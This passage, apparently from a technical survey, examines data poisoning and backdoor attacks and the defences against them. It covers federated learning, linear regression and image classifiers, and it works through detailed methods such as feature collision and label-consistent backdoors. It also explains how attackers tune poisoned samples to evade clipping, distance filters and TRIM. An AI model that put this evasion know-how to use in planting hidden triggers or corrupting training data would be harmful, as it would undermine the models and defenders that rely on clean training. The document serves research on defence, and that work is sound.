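The gradients of the flip and the lookalike are each 6.9 times as long as a clean sample's because the model confidently predicts a class other than their label. The outlier's gradient is 11.5 times as long as a clean sample's. The model's prediction for it is uncertain, so its errors are smaller than the flip's, but its feature vector is more than twice as long as the flip's.

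The outlier doesn't have to be this long, however. Its length is 0.82 times its distance from zero, so at (0, 0, 2) it would be 1.63, shorter than the flip. Moving it closer to zero hides it better but weakens the attack, because the change in the weights shrinks in proportion.

The simplest test rejects any update longer than a fixed limit $M$. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, assumed that attackers would learn the limit and stay just below it. Against such attackers, rejecting long updates is no better than shrinking them to the limit, which is called norm clipping:

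$$\text{clipped update} = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert / M)}$$

They tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with attackers who wanted certain people's 7s read as 1s and multiplied their own updates to outweigh everyone else's. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, while a limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise.

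In the toy model, clipping gradients to a maximum length of 0.36 would leave the honest ones unchanged and shrink every poisoned one to that length. After clipping, a sample with a flipped label would still cancel the contribution of one honest cat, while an outlier would keep less than a tenth of its already small effect and cancel nothing. Clipping therefore weakens the outlier more, although the flipped label is the greater threat.

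Choosing the limit can be difficult because the length of honest updates varies between datasets. *FTA* (2023) proposes a backdoor attack, which makes the model misclassify inputs containing a hidden trigger. In the tenth round, it reports honest updates with lengths of about 0.3 on clothing pictures and 1.2 on handwriting split by writer. Its version of clipping reset the limit every round to the average length after removing the longest and shortest updates. This weakened older attacks on the clothing pictures but failed on the handwriting, where honest updates were long enough for malicious ones to fit under the limit.

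Even a tight limit on length may not be enough. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes a backdoor attack that succeeds despite such a limit, even when the attacker has only a few chances to take part. The paper still recommends limiting length alongside other defences. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median all stopped this attack.

Hong and colleagues tried clipping in ordinary training, where it can limit each sample's gradient separately. With random label flips amounting to 40% of the clean data, a model without clipping lost 2.8% of its accuracy, and the best limit reduced this to 1.1%. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack, whose poisoned samples are calculated to do as much damage as possible, and the loss was 17.8% without clipping and 21.7% with a tight limit.

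For a large network, it also matters which part of the update the server measures. In the earlier ResNet-18 comparison, making the output layer's gradient 11.5 times as long would lengthen the whole model's gradient by only about one part in 351,000. A server that measured only the total length would therefore miss an outlier that was obvious in the output layer, unless the outlier also lengthened the gradients of the earlier layers.

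### FLTrust checks both

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, combined the two kinds of test. The server's own update, $g_0$, comes from a small, clean dataset of typically 100 samples. Each client's update $g_i$ then gets a trust score, which is its cosine similarity with the server's update, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

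$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i$$

Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that these are more likely to be honest.

They tested each part by removing it, using handwritten digits, non-IID data and 20% malicious clients. When the server no longer set negative scores to zero, the error rate under label flipping rose from 5% to 90%. When it no longer rescaled the updates, the error rate under label flipping was still only 6%, but an attack that multiplied its updates by the number of clients raised it to 94%. The server therefore needed to check the direction of updates to stop label flipping, and to rescale their length to stop attackers who write their own updates.

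The server's dataset has to be reasonably representative. With IID digits, Cao and colleagues tried a server dataset in which 80% of the images showed the same digit. The error rate stayed at 5% without an attack but rose to 78% under label flipping.

None of their attacks altered inputs while keeping the labels, but the toy model gives some idea of what would happen. Suppose the server has equal numbers of cats and dogs. A client with only flips or only lookalikes has a cosine of −0.70 with the server and gets a trust score of zero. A client with only outliers has a cosine of zero and also gets no trust, because FLTrust requires some agreement with the honest data.

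A real attacker would probably mix poisoned samples with normal ones. The next table shows the trust scores for a client with one poisoned sample and the length of its gradient relative to an honest client's.

| Client's other data | Poisoned sample | Trust score | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cats, 9 dogs | Flip | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 9 cats, 9 dogs | Outlier | 0.74 | 1.27 |
| 1 cat, 1 dog | Flip | 0 | 2.85 |
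| 1 cat, 1 dog | Outlier | 0.12 | 5.44 |

When there is little poison, the flip gets a higher trust score than the outlier and does far more harm. One flip cancels the effect of about seven correctly labelled cats, because the model already recognises cats and learns little from each new one. The flip also makes the client's gradient shorter than an honest one, so a length limit wouldn't catch it. The outlier doesn't change what the model learns about cats and dogs, but its long gradient turns the average further away from the server's direction.

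The outlier has the advantage only when a client has a lot of poison. No amount of outlier poison can push the cosine below zero, while enough label flips can. But a trust score of 0.12 gives the client very little influence.

### What the toy model leaves out

The attacker in this example chose the feature vector directly. A real attacker changes pixels or measurements, which the earlier layers turn into features. A bizarre image might end up in an unused part of the feature space, among the dogs, or back among the cats.

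The earlier layers also learn from the sample. Backpropagation multiplies each output neuron's error by its weights and adds the results, giving a vector that determines how the earlier layers change the features. This vector is (−0.149, +0.101, 0) for the honest cat and (−1, 0, 0) for the outlier. Training moves the features in the opposite direction to the vector, so the sample becomes more catlike in both cases. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.83, but the outlier's is 5.5 times as long. The flip's vector has a cosine of −0.98 with the honest cat's.

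The outlier might therefore do more damage than we would estimate from the output layer alone. Training pushes the earlier layers to extract cat features from a picture that has none, and those layers process every other picture too. Whether this makes the model worse at classifying normal photographs depends on how much of the network they share with the outlier, which we can't determine from a three-number model. As with label flips, the change would also spread over millions of parameters, making it harder to detect.

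Repeated training also changes the gradient lengths. After the single step described earlier, the outlier's gradient shrinks from 4.08 to 0.79, because the model has mostly learned to call it a cat and no honest client has data that would undo this. The flip's gradient shrinks only from 2.47 to 2.12, and training on honest clients' cats will undo part of that in the next round. A length test is therefore most likely to catch an outlier early in training.

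Hong and colleagues saw a similar decline when they put a white square in the corner of some clothing pictures and labelled them all "coat". At first, the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones. Over 20 passes through the data, the difference shrank and the cosine similarity approached zero. Their attack changed the labels, unlike original-label poisoning, but in both cases the model was learning a feature that the clean data didn't contain.

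### Has anyone tested this?

Most published defences against data poisoning focus on other attacks. Nguyen and colleagues name label flipping and backdoors as the most widely discussed attacks. *FedLAD* (2025), a typical case, presents a general defence against data poisoning and compares it with CONTRA, Krum and others, but the attack in its experiments is label flipping.

*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) defines and tests both kinds of poisoning. In sample poisoning, its term, the attacker adds a disturbance to the input and keeps the label. The experiments used 50 clients with non-IID data, and the 2% to 20% of clients that were malicious poisoned all of their data.

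In FedNIA, the server feeds random noise into each client's model and records how strongly the neurons in every layer respond, rather than comparing updates directly. It trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the responses of the current shared model. If the autoencoder reconstructs a client's responses badly, that client's model is behaving unusually. The server excludes clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average.

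This could work well against outliers, because random noise may activate features that normal photographs don't. In the toy model, any noise with a nonzero third feature would reveal the changed weights, while a test on real cats and dogs would not.

Hallaji and colleagues report that FedNIA kept accuracy fairly stable under both attacks. On handwritten characters, the other methods did much worse under label flipping, but the differences were smaller when the attackers altered only the inputs. That would fit the idea that altered inputs do less damage, but the size and direction of the disturbance also matter, and the paper's definition doesn't specify either. The results measure the final model's accuracy, so they don't show which kind of attacker was easier to identify.

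Hallaji and colleagues cite an inequality showing that no more than a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above its average. FedNIA's exclusion rule can therefore never remove more than a fifth of the clients in a round, which is also the largest share of attackers they tested.

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, claim more directly that altered inputs are harder to detect. They trained a model to separate normal from malicious network traffic, using two clients, one of them poisoned. Flipping 1% of the labels resulted in an accuracy of 4.3%, which they considered easy to notice. Accuracy was about 96% when they instead altered the most informative measurements in 1% of the data.

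The first figure is hard to believe. Random guessing between two classes gives about 50%, and 1% false labels shouldn't make a model wrong almost every time. Nowroozi and colleagues say they tested the models on manipulated data. If that data had swapped labels, a model that was right 96% of the time would score 4%, so the apparent collapse may come from scoring the model against the wrong labels. They also used no detector, and by "detectable" they mean only that the accuracy visibly dropped.

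A search found no published test of a detector built for flipped labels, such as LFighter or AntiFLipper, against attackers who change only the inputs. Hallaji and colleagues compared FedNIA only with general methods, such as clipping, added noise and medians, so their results don't show whether a flipped-label detector would catch these attackers.

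## Linear models, where distant samples are easy to find

A defender who holds the training data can examine every sample, which a federated server can't do. This changes which attacks are easy to hide. Most of the evidence comes from linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. These models are simple enough that an attacker can calculate where a poisoned sample will do the most damage, and that point is usually far from any honest data.

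### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers often call these calculated attacks "optimal". The attacker fixes the label $y_p$ of a poisoned sample and then looks for the most damaging input $x_p$:

$$\max_{x_p}\ L_{\text{val}}(w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ L_{\text{train}}\big(w;\ D \cup \{(x_p, y_p)\}\big)$$

In the right-hand part, the defender finds the weights $w^*$ that give the lowest loss on the training data $D$ plus the poisoned sample. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the input so that those weights give the highest loss on separate validation data. The two problems are nested because every change to the input changes the weights the defender will learn.

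The attacker solves this step by step. After training the model, the attacker calculates how a small change to each feature of the poisoned input would alter the learned weights, and through them the validation loss. The attacker then moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and trains the model again. The input has to stay within the range of possible values, but it doesn't have to resemble real data. The search can get stuck at a local peak, so the input it finds may not be optimal.

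A poisoned sample usually has a false label from the start. According to *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), earlier attacks on classifiers copied random training samples, flipped their labels, and then kept the flipped labels fixed while changing the inputs.

They are still relevant to original-label poisoning because, as with the meeting minutes labelled "spam", a filter that removes the finished sample will do so whether or not the attacker changed its label.

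### What distance buys

A small example shows why the inputs move so far. A classifier has a single feature $x$ and predicts the sign of $wx$. There are five honest samples at $x = 1$ with the label +1 and five at $x = -1$ with the label −1. Minimising the squared error gives

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{10}{10} = 1$$

The attacker adds one sample at $x = d$ with the label −1, which changes the weight to $(10 - d)/(10 + d^2)$. If the weight becomes negative, the classifier misclassifies all ten honest samples.

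| Position of the poisoned samples | Weight after adding one | Number needed to make the weight negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (among honest data) | 0.82 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 12 | −0.01 | 1 |

One sample at 12 has the same effect as eleven at 1. It lies along the feature that the model relies on, but on the wrong side. The outlier in the earlier cat-and-dog example did almost no damage because it lay along a feature that clean photographs never used.

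Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) saw the same thing in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* when they added one optimised poisoning sample to 50 clean ones with two features. The sample moved away from the clean data until it reached the edge of the permitted area, and it shifted the boundary between the classes considerably.

### Filtering by distance

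The filter that Paudice and colleagues propose needs a small set of trusted samples, which the defender has checked by hand. The filter divides these by class and measures how far a new sample is from the trusted samples with the same label. In the simplest version, the score is the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted samples. The defender sets the limit so that, for example, 99% of the trusted samples pass, and discards any new sample that scores above it.

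They tested this on two tasks, averaging the results over ten random divisions of the data. The first was a spam filter with 200 training emails, each reduced to 54 yes-or-no entries for whether it contained certain words and characters. The second was telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 800 training images. The defender had as many trusted samples as training samples. The table shows the error rates with 20% poison.

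| Task and attack | Clean data, no filter | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, optimised samples | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Spam, random label flips | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| Digits, optimised samples | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

On the spam task, the filter removed nearly all of the damage from the optimised samples but less than half of the damage from random label flips. The optimised samples did slightly more damage than the flips without a filter, but with one they added only 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 3.7 for the flips.

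Filtering worked less well on the digits, where the error rate afterward was still almost twice the clean rate. A filter that compares how densely packed each sample's surroundings are did best on spam but worst on digits. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating density with 784 features.

They conclude that flips are the more harmful attack once the defender filters the data. The spam results support this, but the digit results are mixed. On digits, the filter coped well with "informed" flips, in which the attacker picks the samples whose false labels produce the largest errors. Random flips were harder to detect because they were closer, on average, to honest samples with the same label.

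### Why the ranking reverses

In federated learning, flipped labels are what many detectors find most easily. The difference is in what each defender measures.

A distance filter checks whether an input is unusual for its label. Spam and legitimate mail share most of their vocabulary, so an ordinary email with a flipped label may still be reasonably close to other mail in its new class. An optimised sample is far from all other mail, so it is unusual under either label.

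A federated server receives gradients instead of samples, and a false label reverses signs in the gradient even when the input is ordinary. Each client's update also combines the effects of all its samples, so hundreds of flipped labels from one class push the update in the same direction. A distance filter, by contrast, checks each sample separately, and each may be plausible by itself.

An attacker who moves inputs far from the data to avoid a test of update direction would make them easier to spot for a defender who can read the inputs. Flipping labels on ordinary inputs would make the attack harder to spot that way, but more exposed to the test of update direction.

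### Correcting the labels

A defender who can read the data can look for unusual inputs, and also for labels that disagree with those of nearby samples. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) designed a defence of the second kind in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. For each training sample, it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a set threshold, the defence assigns that label to the sample.

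They tested it against a stronger attack than random flipping. The attacker tries flipping every remaining label one at a time, retrains the model each time, keeps the flip that causes the most validation error, and repeats. Finding 20 flips among 100 training samples this way requires training 1,810 models.

Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on digits and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error rate back close to its level without an attack on all three. When there was no attack, relabelling made the model slightly worse because it changed some correct labels where the classes overlap.

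The most damaging flips tend to be deep inside a class, where almost every neighbour has the true label, so relabelling should find them easily. Flips near the boundary have neighbours with more mixed labels. Paudice and colleagues left it to future work to study attackers who choose less conspicuous flips or coordinate them.

These results also make the "optimal" attack look less effective. In the filtering study, 20% optimised samples multiplied the spam error rate by only 1.7, although they multiplied the digit error rate by more than 10. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training methods and amounts of data. Flipping an existing label also has an advantage over adding a poisoned sample because it removes a correct one.

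Relabelling could even help against distant samples. In the one-feature example, the nearest neighbours of the poisoned sample at 12 are the unpoisoned samples at 1, so the defence would change its label to +1. The weight would then be positive (0.14), and the classifier would be right again. But if the attacker put enough poisoned samples at 12, their nearest neighbours would be each other, and the defence would leave their false labels unchanged.

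### Damage minus a penalty

If distance gives the attack away, an attacker can include distance in the calculation. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective:

$$W' = W - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

Here $W$ is the damage that the poisoned input $x_c$ does to the model, $\Lambda$ measures how much of an outlier $x_c$ is, and $\phi$ sets how heavily the attacker weighs $\Lambda$. Setting $\phi = 0$ gives the original attack. A large $\phi$ keeps the input close to honest data, where it does little damage.

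The ideal penalty would match the defender's own test, but the attacker may not know what that is. Frederickson and colleagues therefore tried two simple substitutes. One grows with the distance to the $k$-th nearest honest sample. This worked badly because a different sample can suddenly become the $k$-th nearest, and the search got stuck. The other sets a strict limit $d_{att}$ on the distance $D$ to the nearest sample in the dataset:

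$$\Lambda(x_c) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } D > d_{att} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Within the limit, the attack proceeds as before. It can never exceed the limit, so $\phi$ no longer matters and $d_{att}$ controls the trade-off.

They tried this on three public datasets: emails to classify as spam or not, applications to a Japanese credit company, and the 1984 votes of 435 members of the US House of Representatives, from which the model predicts each member's party. For each dataset, they mixed two poisoned samples with 40 honest ones and ranked them with four outlier detectors. Three of the detectors always gave the original attack's samples the highest scores. With a limit of 1, the poisoned samples almost never had the highest scores, and most scored much lower.

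This shows that the samples became harder to find, but not how much damage they still did. The only accuracy figures come from artificial data, with 50 clean samples in two classes and one poisoned sample. Without a filter, that one sample reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. The filter discarded any sample further than a set distance from its nearest neighbour. With that distance set to 1, 3 and 5, the attack reduced accuracy to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9% respectively.

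Without a filter, accuracy falls towards 87.8% as the attacker's distance limit increases. With a filter, it falls only to about 94%, because once the attacker's limit exceeds the defender's, the filter removes the sample and the damage disappears. The attacker therefore does best just inside the defender's limit, where accuracy drops by roughly 2 percentage points instead of 8.3, a reduction in damage of about three-quarters.

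The three filtered results are almost the same, although a looser filter should allow more damage. They suggest that using a filter makes a large difference, but provide little evidence about how strict it should be. Frederickson and colleagues point out that a strict filter may also reject honest data that has changed over time. A similar trade-off appears in attacks that generate poisoned images.

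### Making up for it with numbers

An attacker who can't place one sample far away can use several closer ones instead. In the one-feature example, if each poisoned sample must be within 1 of the nearest honest sample, the attacker can go only as far as $x = 2$. One sample there leaves the classifier correct, but six reverse it.

Poisoned samples can also make each other look normal. The attack in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) places them in tight groups, so they can pass a filter that measures each sample's distance to its nearest neighbours. Other filters measure the distance to the centre of each class, and a few samples can hardly move that centre. Against these filters, the attack finds the most damaging position within the allowed distance.

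They tested five kinds of filter, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters, but their own attacks did, with only 3% poison. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% on a collection of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. These attackers knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test data and how the defender trained the model.

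The filter of Paudice and colleagues compares each new sample only with trusted ones, so an attacker gains nothing by grouping poisoned samples together. An attacker can still keep each sample just under the filter's distance limit. The filter did well against "optimal" attacks, but those attacks didn't take it into account.

### TRIM and the poison it keeps

Another way to find poisoned samples is to measure how badly the model fits each one. The best-known defence of this kind, TRIM, is for regression, where the model predicts a number such as a house price. The label is also a number, so an attacker can change it slightly instead of having to switch it to another class.

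Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM for a training set with $n$ honest samples and $p$ poisoned ones. It fits a model to $n$ random samples, then refits it to the $n$ samples with the smallest residuals (the differences between prediction and label). It repeats the second step until the selected samples stop changing.

TRIM may leave in some poison with small residuals, but the reasoning is that this poison is close enough to the honest data to do little harm. One attack, with 20% poison, changed the predicted dose of the blood thinner warfarin by 139% for the median patient. With TRIM, the mean squared error stayed within 1% of the clean model's on every dataset tested.

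*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that TRIM depends heavily on the estimate it requires of how much poison there is. If the estimate is too low, TRIM keeps some of the poison, and if it is too high, TRIM throws out useful unpoisoned data. Both increase the error.

TRIM can fail even when it assumes the right number of poisoned samples. For example, the simplest regression predicts the average of its training labels. Suppose the clean labels are 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14, with an average of 10. The attacker adds two poisoned labels, and TRIM correctly assumes there are two.

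| Poisoned labels | Average without a defence | Average with TRIM |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 14 | 10 |
| 13 and 13 | 10.6 | 11.6 |

TRIM removes the two 30s and recovers the correct average. With the two 13s, it discards 6 and 7 instead, whichever samples it starts from. The poison pulls the average up, so the lowest honest labels fit worst, and removing them raises the average further. The 13s did less damage than the 30s without a defence, but they do more under TRIM, and the defender would have been better off not using it.

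Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee for the best possible selection of samples, but it covers only how well the model fits some subset of the honest data. In this example, that subset contains six of the eight honest labels. TRIM kept those six and the model fits them perfectly well, but the guarantee doesn't cover the other two, the 6 and the 7.

Their attacks were a relatively easy test of this. They describe the poisoned samples as similar to the honest data, but their best attacks usually started with labels at one end of the permitted range, which tends to produce large residuals. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a successor called Proda, which fits models to many small random groups of samples and keeps the one with the lowest error. Proda relies on much the same assumption, that any poison left in the best-fitting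 group must resemble honest data and so have little effect.

### Stealthy attacks on regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, challenge that assumption directly. Their attacker changes both inputs and labels and has two competing objectives, the model's error $L$ and the risk of detection $R$:

$$\max\ \ \alpha L - (1 - \alpha) R$$

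Dividing by $\alpha$ gives $L - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}R$, which has the same form as the 2018 formula with $\phi = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The attacks in the study range from $\alpha = 1$, which ignores detection, to $\alpha = 0.1$, where the risk of detection counts nine times as much as the damage. Both objectives first have to be on a comparable scale. Otherwise, the poisoned samples jump straight from far away to close by as $\alpha$ decreases.

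The main difference is that Frederickson and colleagues defined risk by the distance to other samples, whereas this study defines it by the distance to the clean model's predictions. Two lines run parallel to the clean regression line, one above and one below, each separated from it by the typical size of the honest residuals. The risk is the product of the poisoned samples' losses relative to these two outer lines, so it is zero if all the samples lie on one of them. The attacker therefore aims for the edge of the normal scatter, where a sample still pulls the model away from the clean line but has an unremarkable residual.

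These attackers know the training data and the model, but not the defence. They can poison up to 45% of the data, much more than in most earlier studies. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is realistic when the data comes from many identical sensors, because someone who can compromise one can compromise the rest with little extra effort. Such an attacker can make many small changes instead of a few large ones.

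In an artificial example, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned samples but still began to miss some when the poisoning reached around 24%. By then, the model had moved so far towards the poisoned samples that clean ones could have larger residuals, as happened with the 6 and the 7.

The main experiments used data on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. Without a defence, the model's error increased with $\alpha$, so stealthier attacks did less damage. Some defences helped against the most aggressive attack when there was less than about 15% poison, but made the model worse when there was more. Against the stealthiest attack, most defences left the model with a larger error than no defence. Small neural networks were more vulnerable than linear regression, and most defences failed on them too.

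These comparisons show how a defence changes the poisoned model's error, not how large that error is. A defence could increase the error under the stealthiest attack even if the attack itself had barely raised it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that stealthy attacks still cause significant errors. Their curves of undefended error support this conclusion better for moderate settings than for the stealthiest one.

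The setup also put some defences at a disadvantage. Those that take the number of samples to reject as an input, including TRIM, discarded 40% of the data regardless of how much was poisoned. When little was poisoned, most of the data they discarded was clean. This doesn't explain the failures at high levels of poison, where 40% was about right or even too low, but it probably contributed to the poor results elsewhere.

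### Rejecting by uncertainty

The defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of the amount of poison. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each input a predicted value $\mu$ and a variance that shows how uncertain the prediction is:

$$\sigma^2 = \text{noise in the labels} + \text{uncertainty about the weights}$$

BayesClean accepts samples whose labels are within some multiple of $\sigma$ from $\mu$. Poisoned samples that don't fit the honest data make the labels look noisier, which increases $\sigma$ and widens the accepted range. BayesClean is therefore less likely than TRIM, which always removes a fixed number of samples, to throw out honest samples after the poison has shifted the model.

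BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences when attacks were aggressive and little of the data was poisoned. It outperformed most of them when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a defence that uses a small trusted dataset, also did well except on the Boston house prices. BayesClean was also competitive on neural networks, but some defended models were still worse than undefended ones.

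One reason to be cautious about these results is that the rule's formula does not match its description. The description gives an interval around the prediction, but the formula accepts a sample if $|y| \le |\mu + c\,\sigma|$, which limits only how far a label can be from zero. If the software follows the formula, a poisoned label that is too close to zero would be accepted.

The attack also wasn't designed to evade BayesClean. It places poisoned samples at the edge of the normal scatter, about one standard deviation from the clean prediction, but the experiments set the threshold at $c = 0.5$ and rejected everything beyond it. An attacker who knew this could move the samples closer to the prediction. Each would then do less damage, and whether a larger number of them could make up for it remains untested.

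## Image collections that people inspect

The oldest argument for keeping the original labels is that anyone who looks through a collection of photographs will notice a cat labelled "dog". An attacker who expects an inspection therefore has to leave the labels unchanged.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how well people spot poisoned images. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 100 images in each set with a different attack, and hired 48 professional annotators to mark the suspicious ones. The annotators caught 92% of the flipped labels and 89% of the images where both the label and the picture had changed. When only the picture had changed, they missed more than 86% of the poisoned images.

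They also flagged 9% of the clean images, which is about 80 false alarms per set. With flipped labels, more than half of the flagged images would be poisoned. With altered pictures, about one in seven would be, compared with one in ten among images picked at random.

Only one of the 16 sets contained pure label flips, so the 92% figure comes from just three annotators. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and alterations might be easier to see in larger images. The altered images came from attacks that deliberately keep changes small, so the images still matched their labels.

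### Feature collision

A picture that looks fine to a person can still do damage, because two images can be almost identical pixel by pixel and have very different feature vectors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this. The attacker picks a target $t$, such as one particular photograph of a fish that the finished model should call a dog. The attacker can't alter that photograph. Instead, they take an ordinary photograph $b$ of a dog and search for the image

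$$p = \arg\min_x\ \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$. The first term pulls the image towards the fish in feature space, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The result still looks like a dog, so an honest reviewer would label it "dog".

This image is very close to a normal dog image in pixel space, but in feature space it is among the fish, far from the other samples that share its label.

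Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, where a developer takes a network someone else trained, freezes it, and trains only a new output layer. The training set had 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, and the attacker added one image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The attack still succeeded every time when no pixel value could change by more than 2 out of 255.

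The setup helped the attack because the output layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images, so it could fit all of them perfectly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that attackers shouldn't generally expect 100% success.

A person inspecting the images would miss this attack, but a test of gradient direction might catch it. Like the "lookalike" in the worked calculation, the poisoned dog image has nearly the same feature vector as the fish, so its gradient should point against those of clean fish images.

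A defender who has the data can use the same mismatch to find poisoned images. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space, so a poisoned image labelled "dog" stands out if its neighbours are labelled "fish". The method is similar to the relabelling defence that Paudice and colleagues used on linear models, but it measures distance between feature vectors instead of raw inputs.

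The attack gets much harder when the developer trains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned image of a frog, targeting a photograph of an aeroplane. Training changed the early layers until the poisoned image's feature vector was back among those of the other frogs, while the aeroplane's feature vector stayed where it was.

To keep the target and the poisoned images together, the researchers blended a copy of the target into each poisoned image at 30% opacity, and used 50 images made from different originals. The attack worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned images were dogs. When the target was an aeroplane and the poisoned images were frogs, it worked 53% of the time, or 70% if they chose aeroplanes that the model was already unsure about. They admit that the poisoned frogs didn't always look clean.

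### Backdoors with correct labels

Feature collision affects one chosen image, while a backdoor affects any image that carries the attacker's trigger, such as a small black-and-white pattern in the corner. In the standard version, the attacker stamps the trigger on random pictures and relabels them all as, say, "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that about 75 such pictures among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 were enough for the attack to work.

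These pictures are easy to find. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the images in a poisoned training set by loss. The set contained 100 poisoned images, and about 20 of them were among the 300 with the highest loss. A random 300 would include fewer than one on average. Removing those 20 might not stop the attack, since about 80 would remain, but anyone who saw 20 mislabelled pictures with the same pattern in the corner would know something was wrong.

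The attack barely works if the attacker stamps the trigger only on real birds and keeps their labels. Even when Tsipras and colleagues stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the chosen class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. *Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes a newer trigger, describes the problem as a competition between the trigger and the normal features of the class. The model can already recognise a bird by its beak and wings, so it learns little from the pattern.

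We can see this in the earlier toy model by using its third feature, which clean photographs never contain, as the trigger. The push on the weight from the trigger to "cat" is the error at the cat neuron times the trigger's strength, which we can set to 1.

| Picture labelled "cat" | Feature vector | Push towards "trigger means cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cat with trigger | (2, 0, 1) | 0.133 |
| Featureless blur with trigger | (0, 0, 1) | 0.667 |
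| Cat altered to have a dog's features, with trigger | (0, 2, 1) | 0.883 |

The harder a picture is to classify without the trigger, the more the model learns from the trigger. Tsipras and colleagues therefore altered the bird pictures before adding the trigger. One method used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other made small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier, and it worked better. They suggest this is because the pixel changes add features of a wrong class, which the trigger then has to outweigh, while blending only makes the pictures blurry. The last two rows of the table differ in the same way.

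With the pixel changes, 75 pictures were enough for a success rate above 50% in half of the classes. The changes were limited in total size to about 5 out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly. Every image that Tsipras and colleagues inspected still matched its label, and accuracy on normal images didn't visibly change.

Making the trigger pattern faint to hide it meant that 75 poisoned pictures were no longer enough, and the attack needed at least 300. The attacker could partly make up for this by using the full-strength pattern on the finished model. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one succeeded almost always.

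An attacker can recover most of the strength lost by keeping the original labels, but only by making the picture's features resemble those of a mislabelled picture. In the toy model, the altered cat's gradient, like the lookalike's, opposes the gradient of correctly labelled dogs, with a cosine of −0.89.

Later work still treats these backdoors as the weaker kind. *HaS-Nets* (2020), which tested a defence against the GAN version, says they are weaker because they are inconspicuous, and *HalluProbe* (2026) makes the same trade-off between strength and stealth.

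### How the early attacks held up

Both attacks did much worse when other researchers tested them under ordinary conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original setups, with success rates of 92% for feature collision and 86% for the label-consistent backdoor. Feature collision fell to 51% when they trained the model with a more common optimiser and with data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. It fell to 7% when they mirrored the target photograph, a serious problem for attackers who want to fool a camera.

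They also set up a standard test, with 500 poisoned images, pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255, and networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Feature collision succeeded in 1.3% of trials and the label-consistent backdoor in 1%. Data augmentation may be the main reason the backdoor did so poorly. Tsipras and colleagues had found that augmentation made a trigger in one corner useless, so they put the pattern in all four corners.

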